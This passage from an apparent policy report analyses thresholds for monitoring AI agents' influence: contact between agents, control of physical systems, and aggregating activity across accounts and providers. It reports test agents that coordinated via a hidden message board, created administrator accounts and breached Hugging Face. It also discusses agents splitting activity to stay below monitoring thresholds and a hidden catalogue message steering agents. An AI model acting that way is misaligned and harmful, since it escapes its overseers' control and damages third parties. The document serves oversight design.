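An agent called PHASEONE[big] acted as a coordinator, though it had not started the other agents. It joined about ten hours after the board began and sent out hundreds of assignments. Agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. If the 30 were typical, about 360 of the 1,200 agents had received such work, though with a sample this small the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 200 to 570. These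 agents were arguably its sub-agents while they followed its directions. But a registry of which agent started which would have shown no connection, so a monitor would have had to read the messages to find one.

Counting the agents running at once would have been no more useful. The test was supposed to involve tens of thousands of agents, so it would have crossed any plausible threshold at the start, whether or not anything went wrong later.

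Counting the agents in contact with each other might have caught the incident. Two agents are in contact if one reads something the other wrote, and agents belong to the same group if a chain of such contacts connects them. The largest group on the new board grew from one agent to more than 50 within a few hours. A threshold of 50 would have flagged the group about two days before the attack on Hugging Face and 11 days before OpenAI connected its agents with the breach.

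An even lower threshold makes sense for agents that are supposed to be isolated, because a single message shows that the isolation has failed. A deployer can compare actual contact with approved contact, just as it can compare actual compute use with a compute budget. Group size matters even when the deployer has approved the contact, because a larger group can do more damage if something goes wrong.

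Counting contacts is also difficult. All the agents in the test installed software from the same store, so a monitor that treated every user of the store as being in contact would have put them all in one very large group before any of them had sent a message. A monitor that looked only for messages would have had to recognise them, and the agents found a new way to leave messages after OpenAI repaired the store in early July. Counting contacts also misses agents that coordinate without communicating, for example because they run on the same model and reason alike.

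Contact between agents is often useful, so a monitor that flagged every shared forum would also flag productive work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine agents worked on an AI safety research problem and shared their findings in a common forum. They closed 97 per cent of a performance gap, using about $18,000 of compute, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week.

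A flag also wouldn't have helped if people had treated it like the alert on 27 June. The staff who responded to that alert knew that agents were using a message board and still let the test continue. Seeing the number of agents involved rise by the hour might have changed their minds, but nobody can tell from the published accounts.

### Failures that spread between agents

The reason to count contacts is that a failure can spread through them. This is different from a common failure, in which the same fault affects many agents from the start. Let R be the average number of other agents to which a failing agent passes its failure:

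R = contacts per agent × chance that a contact passes on the failure

R is the average number of agents to which one failing agent passes the failure. If R is below 1, the failure dies out after reaching 1/(1 − R) agents on average, including the first. That is two agents if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the failure can spread through most of a large group. If an agent has a 2 per cent chance of passing the failure to each of its contacts, R is 0.4 when agents have 20 contacts and 2 when they have 100.

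This simple model treats every contact as equally persuasive, but it helps explain why the attack on Hugging Face grew so fast. If agents join an attack about 90 per cent of the time when they hear of it, two new contacts per agent raise R to 1.8. The message board let each agent reach hundreds of others.

How sub-agents communicate matters as much as how many there are. In Moonshot's product, sub-agents report to the main agent, so a mistake by one of them should reach the other 299 only if the main agent passes it on. On a shared message board, all 300 could read it at once. A reviewer who knows only that an agent has 300 sub-agents cannot tell how they communicate.

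A connected group can also do things that its members could not do separately. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing the test, because the results would help the others. For these experiments, the organisers sometimes recruited agents that had little of their budget left. The limit on each agent's budget did not stop the group from continuing with other members. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents together reached some milestones that none could have reached alone.

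*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute prepared for the country's government, describes several such failures. These include agents that take over shared infrastructure, agents that overload the people overseeing them, and groups of agents that gain abilities no member has and no principal approved. The Hugging Face incident involved at least the first and last of these.

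Reid and colleagues also consider who can do something about a failure, and they distinguish three settings.

| Setting | Who can act | Who could count the agents in contact |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs all the agents | That organisation, on its own | The same organisation |
| Several organisations use a shared environment under agreed rules | Each organisation for its own agents, and all of them through the rules | Probably whoever operates the environment |
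| Agents meet on the open internet | No central authority, so controls depend on public infrastructure and collective action | Nobody has a full view |

(The last column is an inference and not part of their scheme.)

A deployer can therefore apply a threshold on contact between agents most easily inside its own systems. If its agents use a shared marketplace, it could also ask the operator to report how many outside agents they deal with. Elsewhere, it would need the other parties' cooperation and ways to link agents to their principals.

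The Hugging Face incident moved from the first setting to the third within days. While the agents stayed inside OpenAI's systems, the company could have stopped them alone. In the first hours of 20 July, it disabled 311 parts of the package store that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. But it did not control the systems of Hugging Face, which was already responding to the breach without knowing whose agents were behind it.

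OpenAI and Hugging Face each had part of the evidence. Hugging Face's investigation had found the address of OpenAI's package store. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face three days earlier, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

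## Counting physical systems under control

An agent that controls machines can injure people, and nobody can reverse an injury the way a bank can reverse a payment. The fourth activity that Chan and colleagues suggest flagging is "simultaneous interfacing with a large number of physical systems". They do not define "physical systems" or "interfacing".

### Reading sensors and commanding machines

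Operational technology is programmable equipment that interacts with the physical world. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other US and foreign agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which lists industrial controls, building management systems, fire controls and door-access systems as examples. Cars, drones, warehouse robots and automated laboratory equipment also fit the definition.

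The definition covers equipment that only detects changes and equipment that causes them, but a threshold should count the two separately. A combined count of interfaces would rank an agent that reads 50,000 rain gauges far above one that opens the gates of a single dam, even though only the second can flood a valley.

An agent that can only read data from a physical system still has some influence, because people act on what it reports. CISA warns that AI can produce plausible but false information, and that operators who rely on it may damage equipment or create unsafe conditions. But operators can check a second sensor before they act, while a machine that the agent controls directly carries out its commands at once.

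An overseer should also count the machines an agent can control through other systems. For example, if a company's server can switch every electric heater the company has sold, an agent with a single link to that server can control all of them. Counting these machines is possible only if someone has listed them. CISA recommends an inventory of a plant's AI components and of everything that relies on them. Some industrial devices now come with AI built in, so an owner without an inventory may not know where all of it is.

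### Why the number of machines can mislead

Suppose the company has sold 1.5 million heaters that draw one kilowatt each, and a second agent runs a single power station that produces 1,500 megawatts. Both agents control the same amount of power. A grid must constantly keep supply and demand balanced, so switching on all the heaters at once would strain it about as much as shutting down the power station. A threshold of 1,000 machines would flag the heating agent and miss the power station agent. It would also flag an agent that dims 1,000 ten-watt lamps, which together use only 10 kilowatts.

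The power an agent can switch also changes from hour to hour. If 600,000 of the heaters are already on, the agent can add 900 megawatts of demand or remove 600. A threshold should still use the full 1,500 megawatts, because a fault could occur on a warm night, when nearly all the heaters are off and the agent could add almost that much demand.

Energy is a better measure than power for machines that do harm by hitting someone or falling on them. A mass m has energy ½mv² when it moves at speed v, and mgh when it is held at height h, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A ten-tonne load that a crane holds 50 metres above a street has more than 20 times the combined energy of 2,000 warehouse robots that weigh 100 kilograms each and move at 1.5 metres a second.

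| | Warehouse robots | Crane | DNA synthesiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines commanded at once | 2,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Energy | 0.2 megajoules | 4.9 megajoules | Almost none |
| People within reach | 50 workers | 200 passers-by | Possibly millions, if it helped someone make a pathogen |
| Local safety stop | Each robot stops when it senses a person | A brake holds the load if the power fails | None |

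(All three are invented. A synthesiser makes DNA to order, and its danger lies entirely in what it produces.)

For a machine that moves, the number of people within reach depends on how far it could travel before someone stopped it. If a drone could fly off in any direction,

people within reach = people per square kilometre × π × (speed × time to stop)²

At 20 metres a second, a drone could get 1.2 kilometres away in a minute. That puts about 90 people within reach over farmland with 20 people per square kilometre, and about 32,000 over a city with 7,000 per square kilometre. If stopping the drone took two minutes, both figures would quadruple. One drone could hit only a few of these people, so the measure is a count of people at risk rather than an estimate of injuries.

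A local safety stop is a mechanism in a machine that can halt it whatever the agent commands. Overseers should rate a machine with such a stop as less risky, but only if the agent can't disable it. CISA says language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology. The number of machines matters even when the stops are independent of the agent, because some stops may fail. If each stop fails 1 per cent of the time, a faulty command to 1,000 robot arms will leave about ten moving.

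Counting the machines an agent controls works reasonably well within a fleet of similar ones, because ten times as many delivery drones carry about ten times as much energy. To compare a fleet of drones with a dam, an overseer has to estimate the worst harm each could do.

### Rules for drones and the power grid

US regulators have tried both approaches. For drones, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed rules that depend partly on fleet size. According to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*, operators have so far needed individual waivers or exemptions to fly drones beyond their own sight. The new rules, known as Part 108, would replace these with two kinds of authorisation. Smaller or lower-risk operators would need a permit, while those planning larger fleets or flights over populous areas would need a certificate, which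 brings more FAA oversight (Autonomy Global, 2025).

The FAA's proposal considers the mass of drones and the people below them as well as fleet size. *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025) reports that it covers drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms), including their load, flying no higher than 400 feet. Ignoring air resistance, one drone at the weight limit would hit the ground with as much energy as 264 five-pound drones falling from the same height. PRIA's *FAA Considers Letting Drones Fly Beyond Their Operators' Sight* adds that restrictions would vary with population density and that drones could not fly over open-air gatherings.

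The FAA's proposed Part 108 rule is not yet law. The FAA published the proposal in August 2025, and Congress gave the agency 16 months to finish the rule. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the White House had been reviewing the final version since July 2026 and that the deadline was 7 December. The two kinds of authorisation may well survive, because FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, said the final rule would be very much what the public had already seen. He also said the department had taken extra time to avoid committing to technology that would soon be out of date.

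Under CIP-002, a standard set by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), electricity companies sort the computer systems that control the power grid into low, medium and high impact. The category determines which security requirements apply. FERC, the federal energy regulator, says the purpose is to match those requirements to the harm that the loss, compromise or misuse of a system could do to the grid. Because the categories are based on potential harm, they would cover an idle control system as well as a busy one. FERC has approved the newest version of the standard, which applies to about 1,673 US organisations, according to PRIA's *Grid Cyber Rules Upgraded* (2026).

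A company can't judge consequences from size alone, because some equipment matters because of its role. For example, NERC's *CIP-002-8* covers certain lines that utilities would use to restart power stations after a blackout, even though these lines might carry little power on an ordinary day. Judged by consequences, the server that controls 1.5 million heaters should rank with the power station's control room. But the standard applies to companies that run the grid, so a heater manufacturer would probably fall outside it.

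Deciding what counts as one control system can also be hard. An earlier version of CIP-002 refers to "shared" systems, and in its *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation for Approval of Interpretation*, NERC asked FERC to approve an official reading of the term. The same difficulty arises with AI. If ten copies of an agent each run one generator, no copy controls much, but a shared fault could stop all ten.

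### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

Each of Waymo's driverless taxis runs its own driving software, so a threshold on machines per agent would never flag any of them. But all the cars follow the same rules about when to ask for help, and the same staff answer their requests.

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The car stays where it is until someone answers.

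Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service. Some lights had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, and answers took longer. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5.55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

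Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. The commission requires companies to report stops in which a car stands for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help, and the cars made 1,593 such stops. In more than 96 per cent of them, the car ended up driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and that nobody can be sure a car needed help without reviewing each stop by hand.

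The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, in its account of a March 2026 city hearing. It seems to have counted each stop as a separate car, since only 829 robotaxis were in the area. Its figure of at least 63 retrievals does fit Waymo's percentages.

Very few cars caused the worst consequences. According to SFCTA, at least three of the 829 cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative told the commission in January of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles.

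Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent fault in the cars' software, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) supports this view, reporting that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A test of one car would probably have found it safe, because it is sensible for a single car to stop and check with staff when its software is uncertain. Stopping became dangerous when many cars did it at once and the staff could not keep up.

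### How many reviewers a fleet needs

At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote workers to cars, so the following figures are invented. A company has 800 cars on the road. On a normal day, each car sends a request for help once every two hours, and a reviewer takes 30 seconds, or 1/120 of an hour, to answer it.

reviewers needed = cars × requests per car per hour × hours per request

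normal day: 800 × 0.5 × 1/120 ≈ 3.3

The company has five reviewers on duty, who are idle a third of the time. Then the power fails, and each moving car starts asking about every ten minutes:

power cut: 800 × 6 × 1/120 = 40

The five reviewers can answer 600 requests an hour. If the requests come at random, about 440 cars will be stopped after ten minutes and about 600 after twenty. The queue stops growing at around 700 cars, because a waiting car doesn't send new requests. By then each car waits about 70 minutes for an answer, then drives for ten minutes before it needs to send another request.

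One reviewer can serve up to 240 cars on a normal day but only 20 during the power cut. An overseer should therefore compare the size of a fleet with the number of machines its staff could handle if every machine needed help at once. Five reviewers could handle 100 cars, enough for a fleet of 90, but two could handle only 40. A threshold on fleet size alone would treat both cases alike.

Reducing the number of requests from the cars would be cheaper than hiring 35 more reviewers, most of whom would be idle nearly all year. The original five would be enough if the company could keep requests below 0.75 per car per hour during a power cut. Waymo's changes since December are mostly meant to reduce requests. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests. It has also added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark signals, so that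 staff can act sooner. Waymo said its confirmation rules dated from its early deployment and that it was refining them to suit its current scale. A flag when the fleet passed a certain size might have prompted that revision before the power cut.

A fixed ratio of reviewers to machines would become outdated, because the number of staff needed to help cars will change as a company's fleet grows and its cars learn to handle more situations alone. Waymo makes the same argument against a required response time for the staff who help passengers. A regulator could instead ask an operator to simulate a power cut and show how long its cars would wait, and let the operator choose between adding staff and reducing the cars' requests for help.

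The same arithmetic applies to influence flags. Chan and colleagues suggest pausing flagged activities, which is close to what Waymo's cars did at the lights. If a heatwave pushed 800 building agents over a power threshold in the same hour, their reviewers would face the same kind of queue. The pauses could do more damage than the agents would have, unless each machine had a safe way to wait.

### Guidance on AI in industrial control

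The guidance for factories and utilities from CISA and its partners is voluntary, and it does not set a number of machines above which an AI system needs review. Its recommendations depend more on whether the system only advises or also controls equipment.

When an AI system only gives advice, such as predicting when a generator will need repairs, CISA suggests putting its recommendations through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. CISA also prefers that the plant send data out to the AI system, so that it has no standing connection into the network that runs the machines. An agent set up this way could read thousands of sensors without being able to control any machines.

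The advice is stricter where AI changes how machines run, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. CISA recommends limiting such control unless a person is involved in the decisions. Operators should also be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual operation, and should decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before they switch. An overseer could ask about this fallback when reviewing a flagged agent, since it limits how long a failure can last. Manual fallback may be less reliable than it looks, because operators who leave the work to AI can lose the skill to run the equipment by hand.

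Requiring a person's approval has the same weakness in a factory as on the road, because one fault affecting 300 machines may send 300 requests to the control room at once. CISA does not analyze such a case, but it warns that false alarms from AI distract operators and can lead them into further errors. It advises operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real problems they expect. Human approval is probably most useful for rare decisions with large effects, such as shutting down a generator, while automatic limits suit frequent adjustments to many small machines.

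CISA also recommends logging an AI system under its own identity, separate from those of ordinary users and machines. Like an agent identifier, this would let an overseer count the machines each agent controls.

### Evidence on general-purpose agents

Very little of this evidence concerns general-purpose agents, which can do tasks as different as writing code and running a building. Waymo's software only drives cars. Regulators wrote Part 108 for drone operators and CIP-002 for electricity companies, not to measure an AI agent's influence. CISA discusses agents built on language models, but it places language models mainly in business networks, where they may work on data exported from the machines. CISA was writing in December 2025, and agents have become considerably more capable since.

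The same calculations apply to language-model agents, because a falling load has the same energy, and a queue of 700 requests is the same length, whatever software is in control. Failure rates depend on the software, so Waymo's record at dark traffic lights doesn't show how often a language model would send a wrong command to a pump, or whether it would repeat the mistake on every pump in the plant.

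The systems that a general-purpose agent controls are also harder to count. A taxi company can count its cars, but an agent that manages an office building may control the heating, lifts, door locks and fire alarm. A count of 400 devices would hide the most dangerous combination, in which the alarm stays silent and the doors stay locked during a fire. A reviewer would have to assess what the agent could do with all its devices together.

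The Hugging Face incident showed that an overseer cannot assume an agent will stay where the deployer put it. An agent on a factory's business network might similarly find a way into the network that runs the machines, so a deployer should count every machine the agent could reach if one barrier failed.

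## Adding up activity across accounts, copies and providers

A threshold is of little use if nobody sees enough of an agent's activity to know the agent has passed it. A bank sees payments from its own accounts, a cloud provider sees the hardware it rents out, and a deployer sees the agents it runs. A company's agents can therefore exceed a threshold together without exceeding it at any one of these organisations.

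Suppose a hotel group uses five agents, each from a different software firm, and pays through two banks and a payment service. An overseer wants to review anyone whose agents move more than $100,000 a day.

| Dollars moved per day | First bank | Second bank | Payment service | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies agent | 30,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Repairs agent | 25,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 55,000 |
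| Advertising agent | 15,000 | 20,000 | 15,000 | 50,000 |
| Refunds agent | 10,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 40,000 |
| Travel agent | 10,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 35,000 |
| Total | 90,000 | 80,000 | 70,000 | 240,000 |

Each software firm sees only one row, and each payment provider sees only one column. No row or column total reaches $100,000, so nobody raises a flag. But if all five agents take instructions from the same company inbox, an attacker who got into it could misdirect $240,000 a day.

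If each provider applied the threshold to each agent separately, there would be 15 separate totals, and the group could move almost $1.5 million a day without being flagged. Even if each provider added up all of a customer's agents, there would be three totals, and the group could move almost $300,000 a day.

Reid and colleagues call this a population-scale monitoring gap, in which each organisation can see its own agents but not the wider pattern they belong to. Pooling the records helps only if someone can match them. For example, if the group sends $20,000 from a bank to its payment service and an agent then pays that money to a laundry, the two providers' records add up to $40,000 of payments, though only $20,000 has left the group.

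### Whose activity to add up

An overseer must also decide which activity to count together. The hotel group's supplies agent works in nine sessions a day, and its sub-agents make a quarter of its payments. The software firm that deploys it has 4,000 customers, and other firms' agents run on the same model.

| Unit | Dollars moved per day | A failure that this total would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Session | 5,000 | One task gets stuck in a loop |
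| Agent | 45,000 | A false entry in the agent's memory affects every session |
| Agent with its descendants | 60,000 | The agent passes a bad instruction to its sub-agents |
| Principal | 240,000 | An attacker steals the hotel group's login |
| Model | 1.5 billion | A malicious message works on every agent that uses the model |
| Deployer | 200 million | The software firm sends out a faulty update |

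A session is one conversation or task with its own history. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each session its own identifier, because two sessions of the same product can behave differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one. These identifiers help investigators, but a count by session resets to zero whenever the agent starts a new task.

Counting by agent avoids this, but the overseer has to decide when an agent stops being the same one. If the software firm replaces the model behind the supplies agent, the new version may behave differently but can still spend the same money, so an upgrade should not reset the count. The opposite problem occurs when an agent's abilities change but its authorisations stay the same. The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation, calls this "identity drift", according to Biometric Update's *Kantara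 finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*.

Including an agent's descendants in the total counts the work it delegates. But if the sub-agents run with other deployers, no single deployer's records will cover the agent and all its descendants.

The principal's total is probably the best default for money, because it covers everything that one company's mistake or one stolen login could affect. It also includes activity that is split among copies. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents for each known principal. If each agent could move $1,000 a day without being flagged, a principal with 88 agents could move $88,000 a day.

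None of these four totals would reveal a fault that unrelated users share. Suppose a message hidden in an online catalogue made the model overpay, and 1,000 unconnected companies each lost $2,000. The combined loss would be $2 million, but no company's total would look unusual. Only records covering all of the model's or the deployer's users could show the pattern. The model's total is better here because the message could affect customers of several deployers, whereas a deployer's faulty update would affect only its own customers.

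A popular model's total activity will exceed any threshold meant for a single company, so a high total is weak evidence that something is wrong. A sudden change in the total, or in how similarly its users' agents behave, is more informative. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al.) suggests monitoring this kind of collective activity. It points out that one agent rapidly moving money between organisations may be harmless, but a vast number doing so at once could crash a market.

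### Identifiers that link an agent's activity

To add up activity across organisations, an overseer needs an identifier that stays the same across them. Agents' existing credentials don't provide one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OAuth tokens, which let software act on a user's account at a particular service. A token for one service can't link the agent to its activity elsewhere, or link sub-agents to the agent that created them. IP addresses are also unreliable, because they can change and several users can share one.

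*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work only within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. The hotel group's customer number at its first bank is local, so the second bank can't use it to identify the group. A global identifier could connect the group's records at the two banks.

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues describe an ID as an identifier plus attributes, which are any facts that might matter to someone dealing with the agent. Their simple identifier has one part for the system and one for the session. An overseer could use the first part to add up the activity of everyone who uses the same system. As a starting point, they suggest including attributes such as documentation of the system, a record of past incidents, and links to the IDs of the agent's ancestors and descendants.

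They illustrate these links with an agent that directs sub-agents to make scam calls, some through other deployers. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID with the call. After victims complain, investigators follow the links to the original agent and its user. The same links would let an overseer add the sub-agents' activity to the original agent's total.

Other designs contain more information. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) includes the agent's owner and deployer, its software version, its creation and expiry dates, and a cryptographic fingerprint of the model. The owner is the essential item for a threshold on the principal's total. If all five of the hotel group's agents carried the same owner reference number, the three payment providers could report $90,000, $80,000 and $70,000 under that number, and the overseer would find the $240,000 total.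 With identifiers that named only the agents, the overseer would see five separate totals, none above $60,000.

The deployer would normally issue the ID and send it with each of the agent's requests. The recipient then has to check that nobody altered the ID on the way, that the supposed issuer really issued it, and that it belongs to this agent. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and digital signatures confirm the issuer. Confirming that the ID belongs to the agent requires a secure link between the ID and what the agent sends. For this, Chan and colleagues suggest borrowing from existing standards that record where images and other content came from.

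Even a genuine ID can contain false information, so someone also has to vouch for its contents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A study from 2009 found that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than those it did not. An overseer that relied on certified IDs would need to check the certifiers too.

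Some agents will have no ID. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends that services still let them in, but perhaps limit how fast they can act. A payment service might let an unidentified agent make small purchases but require an ID for a large transfer. This would reduce the activity missing from the overseer's totals without shutting out unidentified agents. Such agents are hard to recognise, though, because people and ordinary programs don't carry agent IDs either.

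### The state of identity standards in late 2026

Companies can already identify agents in some settings. For example, Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks involved see that an agent made a purchase, according to Reid and colleagues. But no widely accepted standard lets an overseer add up one principal's agents across all the organisations they deal with.

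The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the problem. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), published in February, sets out a draft plan. NIST received about 650 responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Respondents disagreed on whether to adapt existing standards or write new ones, though more favoured adapting. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, said that standards are normally much more mature when NIST begins this kind of work.

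NIST has since published a series of blog posts. In the first, *Back to the Future*, Fisher (2026) argued in August that agents need the same identity foundation as people and other software. A second post in October set out ten principles. They give each agent its own identity, separate from its user's but traceable to whoever launched it, and call for records that the agent can't alter. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten. In November, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) still described NIST's demonstration project as planned.

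Other organizations are working separately on how to identify AI agents. In April the Decentralized Identity Foundation announced a new name for its framework, "Know Your Agent Operating System" (*DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS*, 2026). Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, recounts that the subject came up repeatedly at IETF 127, a meeting of the group that develops many of the internet's technical standards. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, has also set up a group on the topic. If these bodies produce incompatible identifiers, an overseer may not be able to combine them.

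A World Bank assessment from November suggests that linking an agent to its principal will be harder than recognising the agent's user. According to Biometric Update's *World Bank, ITU*, the bank's specialist Marie Eichholtzer rated how well national digital identity systems could answer four questions.

| Question | Rating |
|---|---|
| Who approved the action? | Strong |
| On whose behalf is the agent acting? | Partial |
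| May this person represent the company? | Weak |
| Does the agent have authority for this particular action? | To be built |

A threshold on the principal's total depends on the second and third answers. The third answer concerns companies and is among the least reliable, but agents that spend company money are likely to have the most influence.

### Accounts under common control

Financial regulators faced a similar problem with people before AI agents existed. The SEC's rule on large traders, described earlier, requires each firm to add up its own activity across all the accounts for which it makes investment decisions, including accounts it controls through other firms. The rule presumes control if, for example, one firm can vote 25 per cent or more of another's shares. It also forbids firms from separating their accounts to avoid registering.

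This design works because the trader knows about all its accounts, while each broker knows only some of them. The trader's identification number then lets the SEC combine the brokers' records. Brokers must also watch for customers who seem to have reached the threshold without registering.

The hotel group could likewise add up the payments of its five agents, register with the overseer, and give its number to all its banks and software firms. If it also controlled a catering company whose agents moved $90,000 a day, it would report a combined $330,000 a day. If it owned only 10 per cent of the caterer and had no other control over it, the two would normally count separately.

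Such a rule would require a new definition of control, since the SEC's definition concerns investment decisions. A reasonable one would cover any agent whose goals or permissions the principal can set. The principal would also have to know which agents it has, and a large company may not know this if its departments buy their own. More fundamentally, ownership records can't show every way agents come to act together. The message in the catalogue would make agents from 1,000 unrelated companies behave as if they had a common owner. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent gave work to others it had not started. A rule on common control therefore needs to be combined with totals by model and deployer, and with counts of agents in contact with each other.

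### Splitting

Any threshold gives people a reason to split their activity into parts that each stay below it. US law on cash reporting counters this in two ways. First, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they were made by or for the same person on the same business day. Second, splitting a cash transaction to avoid a report has been a crime since 1986, even if the money is legal. In 1994 the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew that splitting was illegal, but Congress removed this requirement later that year.

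Prosecutors still have to prove that the purpose was to avoid the report, which would be difficult with agents. An agent may divide a job among sub-agents to finish it sooner, and a company may use three payment providers in case one fails. An agent trained to finish quickly could also conceivably learn to stay below thresholds that cause delays, without anyone intending it. A rule that adds up activity regardless of intent would cover these cases, which a ban on deliberate splitting would miss.

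A simple formula shows how much the choice of rule matters. If an overseer keeps k separate counts, each with a threshold L over a window of T days, then over D days

largest total without a flag ≈ k × L × (D / T)

With 15 separate counts and a daily threshold of $100,000, a principal could move about $45 million in 30 days without a flag. Combining the counts under common control into one reduces the total to $3 million. Adding a 30-day threshold of $500,000 reduces it to $500,000, because the principal could no longer stay just below the daily threshold every day. Together, the changes reduce the total by a factor of 90. However, the longer window requires someone to keep the records for 30 days.

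An overseer could also keep the threshold secret. Reid and colleagues recommend this for automatic limits on shared resources, so that agents can't exploit them. But a principal can't register itself on reaching a threshold it doesn't know. A system like the SEC's therefore needs a published threshold, and has to rely on adding up activity well enough that splitting it is not worthwhile.

### Privacy and power over the market

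The records needed to add up agents' activity can also reveal a lot about people. If someone's agent books a clinic appointment, pays a union subscription and writes to a divorce lawyer, each organisation learns one fact. A shared identifier would let anyone with access to all three records combine those facts. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues accept that, if agents do much of what people now do themselves, information about agents may amount to information about their users. Companies could also use the identifier to track people across services, much as they use cookies to track them across websites.

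Leaving out the user's name would not guarantee anonymity, because the times and details of an agent's actions may be enough to identify the person. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that reduced anonymity could deter whistleblowers, and that leaked activity records could help attackers choose valuable targets. A register of influential agents would be especially useful to attackers because it would list the agents with access to the most money.

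The second objection is that certification could give some deployers too much power. If banks and other services accepted only agents from certified deployers, people would have to choose among those deployers even if none suited them. Chan and colleagues give the example of a user who needs an agent that works in a language few deployers support. Certification could also protect large deployers from competition, and relying on fewer deployers would make shared failures worse. If one deployer kept the register for everyone, it could see how much business its competitors' agents were doing.

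The same paper suggests several ways to reduce these risks. One is to share only summary statistics. This works well for totals by model or deployer, because an overseer can learn that a model's agents moved $1.5 billion without learning who used them. But it doesn't work for a threshold on principals, because a total for all of a bank's customers can't show that the hotel group has exceeded $100,000.

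Providers could still avoid reporting most of their customers. Suppose each one reports only customers above some minimum. If the minimum were $100,000, the overseer would miss the hotel group, as before. But if a customer's agents move more than $100,000 through three providers, at least one provider must handle more than a third of that. It is therefore enough to set

minimum for reporting = threshold / number of providers

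With three providers, the minimum is about $33,000. Once one provider reports a customer, the overseer can ask the other two about that customer alone. The overseer keeps no records on customers who are below the minimum at every provider. This protection weakens as the number of providers grows, because the minimum falls, to about $3,300 with 30 providers.

Another suggestion is to limit who can see the records and in how much detail. An overseer could see totals under code numbers, and learn the name behind a number only after giving an independent adjudicator a good reason. This suits influence flags, because nobody needs the name until a total exceeds the threshold. It protects people from curious officials, but much less from someone who steals the whole database or a government that changes the rules. Flanagan's question of what identification means for the people behind the agents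 therefore applies even to a well-run system.

Chan and colleagues also mention data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide how others may use the data. A trust could prevent a dominant deployer from controlling the register. But the trust would then hold the records, so it would need protection from the same thieves and governments, and its representatives would need to be independent enough to refuse a request from either.

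The most practical suggestion is probably to start with business use. Chan and colleagues think that visibility into businesses' agents may matter more than visibility into personal ones, and that rules could apply only to businesses above a certain size. Large companies already keep detailed accounts, and their agents are likely to have most of the influence that thresholds are meant to detect. Their records would still contain some personal information, such as employees' salaries in a payroll agent's records. The rules would also not cover a wealthy individual with many trading agents, so an overseer might need to include very large personal accounts.

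### Agents on private hardware

When people run agents themselves, no deployer can issue identifiers or add up activity. If the hotel group moved its supplies agent to its own server, the software firm would no longer see the agent's $60,000 a day. The two banks and the payment service would still see the payments but might not know an agent had made them.

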